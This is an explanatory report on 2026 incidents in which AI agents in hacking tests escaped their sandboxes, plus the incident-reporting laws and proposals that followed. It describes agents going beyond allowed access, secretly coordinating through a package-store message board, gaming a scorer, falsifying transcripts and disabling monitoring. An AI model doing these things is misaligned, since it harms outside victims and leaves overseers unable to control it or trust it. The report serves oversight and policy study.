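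Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work separately in a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) with no direct internet access. But the agents shared access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

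OpenAI's staff had already seen these limits fail. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory on 12 May, and by 26 May some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did with the information. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

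On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI doesn't report anyone discovering this before 5 July.

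They found out because the agents' heavy use had knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. This time the responders discovered the unauthorised administrator access. They took Artifactory down, kept a copy of its contents, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and told its maker about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

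The repair fixed particular weaknesses in Artifactory but did not stop agents from looking for weaknesses and telling each other what they found. Someone had to connect the May observation, the June alert and the July outage to see that problem, and OpenAI's account suggests that nobody with the authority to stop the tests did.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed signals, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response." An alert about hacking is much less informative when it comes from a test of hacking, and the staff on call in June presumably saw a lot of alarming activity that the test was meant to produce. But the scanning was in OpenAI's own research network, outside the agents' assigned targets, and the responders needed to act on that distinction.

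### How OpenAI learned it was responsible

Hugging Face itself detected the attack. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the combination of several alerts revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, summarised by the Italian firm noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first action came on 9 July and the last on 13 July, after the security team cut network access.

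Hugging Face told its users in *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. Staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

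Hugging Face learned a great deal from the log about what the attacker had done, but very little about who it was. The company wrote that it did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with none. Both guesses were wrong, as the model mainly responsible was a prototype that only a small number of people at OpenAI had ever used.

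OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day. According to OpenAI, it wanted to know whether the attack, which its own agents had carried out, had affected any of its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this inquiry to 16 July instead, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

The alert that eventually led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned agents in later test runs, which had started to break into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents gained further control during the roughly five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests. The responders did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

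On 20 July, OpenAI went through files that the agents had stored with an outside service, which it doesn't name, and found login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its systems had been broken into. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

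Two companies had independently recorded the same credentials, account and server, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved. But OpenAI's discovery also depended on luck. The alert was set off by an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI states played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI, but OpenAI would then have learned about its agents' actions from Hugging Face.

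OpenAI has since widened its monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to build a monitor that catches a particular attack after reading about it. An earlier warning also wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The more important change may therefore be a new rule that OpenAI expects the people alerted to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

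### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research and was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

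OpenAI changed how it selected transcripts between visits, which affected what the team could conclude. At first it provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample chosen that way, almost any agent on the message board would look like an attacker. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. Some of these were also in the first set. In total, the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long and all including the agents' reasoning. The team also had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

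To test how complete their sample of agents was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had gaps. This check is unusually good for an investigation of this kind because it estimates how much activity the sample missed and doesn't depend on OpenAI's word.

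Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of the prototype, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments, so probably a few per cent or less of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. Their instructions clearly told them to use one specified weakness in each target program, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their task. Many of the tasks were impossible. The people who built ExploitGym had not intended this, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had suspected it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks,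 or 22 per cent, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

METR's team cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's scoring did not check which weakness an agent had used, so a model could have received credit for exploiting one of those programs in another way.

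The more important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI says the attack was an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not do. If so, a developer that only hides its answer keys will not remove the main reason for the attack. The outside account is more detailed on this point and rests on messages that the team traced to the agents that wrote them, so it probably deserves more weight.

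The team relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked selected passages by hand. The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which led them to describe its conduct too kindly.

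GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had. Counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable despite this risk, since the team could check them in other ways, but descriptions of what the agents were thinking are less so. The researchers say people would have done better work but could not have read this much in the time available.

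Some of the records were unreliable. Agents had been trying to make their transcripts look innocent to the scorer, and the team found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of these entries were small and obvious tests. The researchers think agents are unlikely to have made larger changes, partly because they would expect to have seen some intermediate cases, but a successful deletion would be hard to find.

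METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how it had trained the prototype. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting other developers to invite investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by the findings.

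The investigation's largest limitation is its scope, which OpenAI and the team agreed on. It covered seven questions about the agents and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The team did not examine the training runs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the strength of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. It also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication.

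METR's report therefore gives good independent support to the account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but none to the account of why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them. Everything known about the late-May observation, the decision on 27 June and the restart on 7 July comes from OpenAI.

### Finding the Medicare breach in old records

OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing records of past training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, without any alert pointing to it. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to documents that Information Age describes.

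An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models had been researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

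OpenAI could discover this only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after a month, it would have had nothing to search in August. Apparently no one in Canberra had noticed the intrusion, and searching old transcripts may be the only way to find one that does no visible damage.

At 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in an email to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Nobody read the message until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff started testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

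The agency caused some of this delay. But OpenAI had known for at least four weeks by then, and it chose a channel meant for outsiders who find bugs. Its own agent had already used the weakness to enter a government system, so OpenAI should have phoned someone senior, whether or not any law required a report.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how long the company had taken. It also reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also covers Albanese's criticism of the company's response. Emails from before the announcement show that government staff worried OpenAI might go public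 before they did.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The company was in a good position to know, since it had a transcript of the commands the agent sent and the replies it received. Services Australia would still need the portal's own logs to check whether this agent, or another one, had done anything that OpenAI's review missed.

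### Traces that outsiders found

After July, several groups searched public websites for traces left by AI agents. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that four researchers found on a small, volunteer-run German wiki. The agents had been sharing answers to research tasks and ways around their restrictions. The wiki's owner had been deleting the posts.

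The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is weaker evidence than matching credentials because models can be wrong about who made them and anybody can type a company's name. The researchers also believe that OpenAI discovered the board and said nothing. If so, detection took much less time than the 4 September publication date suggests, and OpenAI's failure was not disclosing what it found. Only OpenAI's internal records could show when its staff knew.

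*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger search. It began with urlquery.net, a service that visits web addresses for people who want to check whether they are safe, and keeps public records of these visits, or scans. The researchers, several of them at the nonprofit Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They link at least part of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They found solid evidence of agent activity from 6 March, about two months earlier than in previously reported cases.

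The records include three attempts to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA, and the Australian health institute that appears in the Medicare case. Cable's team dates the attempt on the institute to 20 and 21 June, a day or more after the Medicare breach, so it may be a separate event. The team published this on 23 September, just before the Australian government's own announcement.

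Two other reports used the same kind of evidence. Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, reported another finding on 27 September. Three days later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added records from a Portuguese web archive. They described two failed and rather crude hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Canada's national library and archives. They found no case in those records of agents reaching information that was not already public.

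These searches are biased because they can find only agents that happened to pass through a service with public records. They are therefore a poor guide to how many agents misbehaved in total, and they may make OpenAI look worse than a rival whose agents used private routes. They are still useful because they don't depend on a developer's willingness to look or to publish.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents of its own and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", and it discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

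Delays that long make such lists weak evidence of whether the controls OpenAI added in July have worked. If cases take two or three months to be discovered, a list published in mid-October would contain few from August and September even if agents were misbehaving as often as before.

### Tests run by other organisations

Developers also give outside testers access to their models, and the testers then hold the records first. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reached a real website during a test by the security laboratory Irregular, which had misconfigured the test environment and left the model connected to the internet. Much of OpenAI's account of what followed relies on Irregular's investigation, which found that the model had used login details for the site. The investigation had identified no effect beyond the site's own data. Irregular paused the tests and said that other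 developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

A more troubling case occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its report on unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests was public by 26 August, when METR's team cited it.

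### What a root-cause investigation needs

A developer can match a few credentials to establish that its agent entered a system. Investigators need much more information to find out why it did so and to prevent it from happening again.

Investigators need to know the order of the agents' actions. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's team included only approximate start and end times for each run, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The victim's records also help establish timing, and are harder for the agent to falsify. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

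An agent's written reasoning can show what it was trying to do when its actions are ambiguous. But this is the agent's own account, and the reason a model states may not be what produced its behaviour. Investigators can test the cause better by rerunning the agent with one condition changed, such as the instructions or whether the task is possible, and counting how often the behaviour returns. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered.

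Investigators need access to the model to rerun an incident, but keeping it available conflicts with safety. OpenAI shut the prototype down and locked its files away, which was sensible because the model had just attacked two companies, but this also prevented METR's researchers from questioning it. Keeping a copy on computers with no outside connection would meet both needs, with some expense and risk.

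OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that agents had been rewarded for cheating, and that probing of forbidden systems had become more common during one of the runs that produced the prototype. The rewards are a plausible cause, and developers can act on this finding now. But OpenAI was analyzing its own records, and the increase in probing during training does not by itself show that the rewards were responsible. OpenAI's report does not describe a direct test, such as training a similar model without those rewards and giving it the same tasks.

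Finally, investigators need to know what people did. The agents found a way out in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so for most of that time the decisive failures were human. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response. An outsider checking that review would want the on-call notes from 27 June, the team's messages after it saw the board in May, interviews with whoever approved the restart on 7 July, and any rules then in force about when to stop a test.

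## Reporting incidents to governments

OpenAI chose to let METR's researchers see its records of the Hugging Face attack. A reporting law requires developers to tell the government about such events, but only those that meet a *reporting threshold*, the severity or type of event at which the duty to report begins. California and the EU already have such laws for developers of the most capable models, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Their thresholds differ, so the same attack can count as a serious incident under one law but not have to be reported under another.

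### Who must report what

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that adds detail to the duty for general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
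|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
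| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same list as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No routine publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
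| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | The same harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulators | No routine publication | As for Article 55 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two state laws and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

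- somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's trained parameters without permission, and a person is injured or dies as a result;
- a *catastrophic risk* comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

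A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that no human is supervising.

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is probably not on this list. Nobody has lost control of the model in the usual sense, and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The EU's definition is wider and includes deaths that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly." But a developer has to accept that its system may be linked to a death before reporting it, and OpenAI denies any link in the Raine case. Reporting laws therefore currently add little for the kinds of harm alleged in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

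The state deadlines also don't limit how long a company can take to notice an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, discusses the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the problem in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would apparently have met it, because the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI would have missed the same deadline in the Medicare case, where it told the Australian agency at least 29 days after documenting the breach.

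Reporting deadlines can shorten the time between discovery and report, but not the time before discovery. They also give a company a small reason not to search its old transcripts, because the deadline starts only when the company discovers a breach.

In California, developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential website, linked from Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the same page. This requirement matters for models like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. But a company's summary of what it thinks could happen is a poor substitute for a report of what its agents did.

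### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Three of the four categories in California's law are easy to rule out, because nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The fourth is deception, and agents had tried to make their transcripts look innocent to the automatic scorer. They did this during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, so the exemption for tests of deception may not apply.

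The argument would then be about whether the agents' conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To methodical readers of the statute, an AI that escapes from its test environment and attacks another company seems like decent evidence of that. However, the agents were mainly trying to get better test scores, and the law provides no way to measure the increase in risk. California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI. New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition is similar and would probably have led to the same result.

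The EU's definition fits the attack more closely. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. If those held personal data, the attack may have involved a breach of data protection law, which the EU treats as protecting a fundamental right. The Code of Practice also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, the deadline would have been 25 July.

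GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it is less clear that OpenAI was required to. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release. Most of the agents involved were running on the unreleased prototype, although some ran on a model that customers could already use. Article 73 does not apply, because a hacking test is not one of the high-risk uses it covers.

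Once the EU AI Office receives a notice, it can demand documents from the developer and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. GovAI points out that EU rules still don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

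The government definition that best fits the Hugging Face attack is in voluntary guidance from three US federal agencies: NIST (standards), NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The attack meets every part of that definition, because the agents broke out of the limits OpenAI had set and neither OpenAI nor an attacker had told them to.

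The federal definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer, so it would also have covered the agents' forbidden internet access in late May and their takeover of OpenAI's internal software store, which the company discovered on 5 July. A developer that used this definition and reported promptly would have told the government about at least one incident while there was still time to prevent the attack.

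If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, so it is not primarily a control incident. The distinction is sensible, since the two kinds of incident need different fixes, but it is awkward in practice because a company may have to find out why an agent acted before it knows which kind to report.

### Washington's guidance and demands

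The guidance's ten practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and recommends that companies keep logs that are hard to tamper with and write a report after each event.

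Several of the recommendations seem to match what went wrong at OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run. The guidance also warns companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents.

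The guidance is much less useful for counting incidents, because each company sets its own severity scores and the agencies have put off setting a common scale. One company might log every attempt to reach a blocked website as an incident, while another logs only successful break-ins. Even the agencies' descriptions differ. In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance also includes events that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that read only the press release could reasonably conclude that the May and June events at OpenAI didn't count.

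Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the president's AI task force responded the next day by demanding that developers disclose incidents. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force's statement called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement named no penalty for noncompliance and no means of enforcement.

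The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders warned that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated, but the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

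By 12 November the task force was discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, describes these as possible approaches, not an adopted rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could go further. Six House members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the final R in its name stands for "Reporting". For now, a developer that ignores the task force risks angering it and perhaps losing government contracts. That risk may be enough to persuade a large company, but it is hard for anyone else to rely on.

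Another question is who should report when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to do. The company that built an application may well see a failure first, but the three state laws put their duties on the model's developer.

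### What developers disclose without being made to

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It has also set itself deadlines for disclosing such cases. This is more than most companies in other industries do without a legal duty, and it gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to. But OpenAI still decides what counts as a case and can change its deadlines.

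A California lawsuit provides a rough check on how complete such lists are. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers are right and cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew about.

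These numbers are uncertain because they come from a complaint, OpenAI may still have been investigating some of the cases, and one published case could cover several events. But the real total could also be well above 80, since a company can acknowledge only what it has found. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

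Developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they share:

- exploitable flaws in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
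- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

An agent that leaves notes for other agents in a software store does not clearly fit any of these categories, although a developer could probably interpret the last one broadly enough to include it. A warning of that kind in May might have led other companies to check their own test environments. It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works in general. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the arrangement's implementation and use unclear.

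The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting and is wary of some versions of it. It warns governments against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against rules under which sharing a warning with a rival accidentally triggers a duty to report. The worry about sharing is a good one, because companies would respond to such rules by sharing less. The worry about deadlines is easier to deal with. The EU's Code of Practice already lets a developer send a short initial report and fuller ones later, so a company can report an attack within five days without yet understanding it.

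### Near misses and GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's brief starts from the fact that the public learned of the 2026 incidents through independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. It concludes that the reporting laws have gaps, and makes seven recommendations:

1. *Require reports of near misses.* OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet weeks before they attacked anyone.
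2. *Cover training, testing and internal use.* The Hugging Face attack began in a test.
3. *Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.* METR's team could examine only the questions that OpenAI agreed to.
4. *Make agents easier to attribute.* Hugging Face could not tell from its own log whose agents had attacked it.
5. *Specify which data developers must keep.* OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it had kept its transcripts.
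6. *Try out safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.*
7. *Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.*

Not all of the examples are GovAI's, but they suggest that the first two proposals would make the most difference. Without them, an event like the one in late May stays below the threshold, and nothing prompts the government to investigate it, attribute it or follow up.

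The usual objection to reporting near misses is that there are too many of them. The federal guidance counts any event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. OpenAI's review for the Medicare case spanned billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million contained a near miss, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, and a small state office could not read them all properly. Companies might also bury a serious event among trivial ones.

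But a law could require only a monthly count of minor near misses, and a full report when an agent has defeated a control, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over the software store. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both actual harm and near misses as incidents, and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mixture, plus a third channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. A public channel would help with harms that leave no trace in a developer's records, but only if somebody reads the messages promptly, which Services Australia did not do with OpenAI's email.

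### Lessons from medicine and aviation

Researchers at Stanford University have argued for an AI version of medicine's *adverse event reporting*. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report bad outcomes after people take a drug, usually without having to prove that the drug caused them, and a public agency looks for patterns. The researchers argue that testing before release misses some harms, and that legislators could use a record of real harms to see where new rules are needed. Governments could start with a small system and expand it.

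Reporting systems in medicine work even though they miss most of the incidents they are meant to record. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reported reactions with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and among studies of particular serious reactions the median was 85 per cent. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal incident systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

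At a reporting rate of 6 per cent, 1,000 cases of a reaction produce about 60 reports, enough for an analyst to notice, but 20 cases produce only about one, which is easy to overlook. AI developers and regulators should therefore expect user reports to reveal common harms and miss many rare ones.

Aviation is the more popular precedent, largely because people report near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that collects these reports confidentially from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It now receives more than 100,000 a year. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Reporting is voluntary, so NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

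The comparison between aviation and AI is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. A pilot who reports a mistake is one of hundreds of thousands, so removing the name conceals who it was. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so everyone would have known which company was behind an anonymous account of an agent attacking a site for sharing AI models. Pilots also report to NASA, which cannot punish them, whereas California's developers report to an emergency agency in a state whose attorney general can sue them. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than a crashed aircraft. Apparently nobody in Canberra noticed that an agent had been in the Medicare portal.

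AI has one advantage over both. A doctor who doesn't report a rash may leave no record of it, whereas developers can keep a transcript of everything an agent does. An outside auditor could read a random 1 per cent of a company's test runs and count the control incidents. If the auditor found ten, the company probably had about 1,000 in all, though with so few found, anything from 500 to 1,800 would be plausible. If the company had reported 50, its reporting rate would be about 5 per cent. Medicine needed decades of special studies to get estimates like this, but an AI regulator could get them every year if the law required developers to keep the transcripts and let auditors sample them.

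### Candour and liability

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people who report in good faith from some legal consequences. As Hoefer points out, a frank report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, information that would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company's lawyers will therefore want the report to be late, short and vague. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that protection from liability would make companies less reluctant to report frankly.

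The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, provides evidence for both sides. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under the law of *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI's poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

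California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research report on how capable models become harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers will have noticed, and a company that publishes an embarrassing finding and sees it cited in a lawsuit a month later has good reason to publish less next time. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

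The complaint also says that OpenAI's agents "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." This seems very similar to the fourth category in SB 53, although California officials had said in September that the attack fell below that law's threshold. The two positions can be consistent, because SB 53 also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a developer might reasonably wonder how the state can treat the same conduct as too minor to report and serious enough to be a public nuisance.

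On the other hand, OpenAI voluntarily published 27 incidents but allegedly acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, who had opened an inquiry in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. If the allegation is accurate, legal pressure revealed at least 53 incidents that months of voluntary disclosure had not. People who have been harmed also have a claim to compensation, and it would be odd for them to lose it because the company that harmed them reported the incident.

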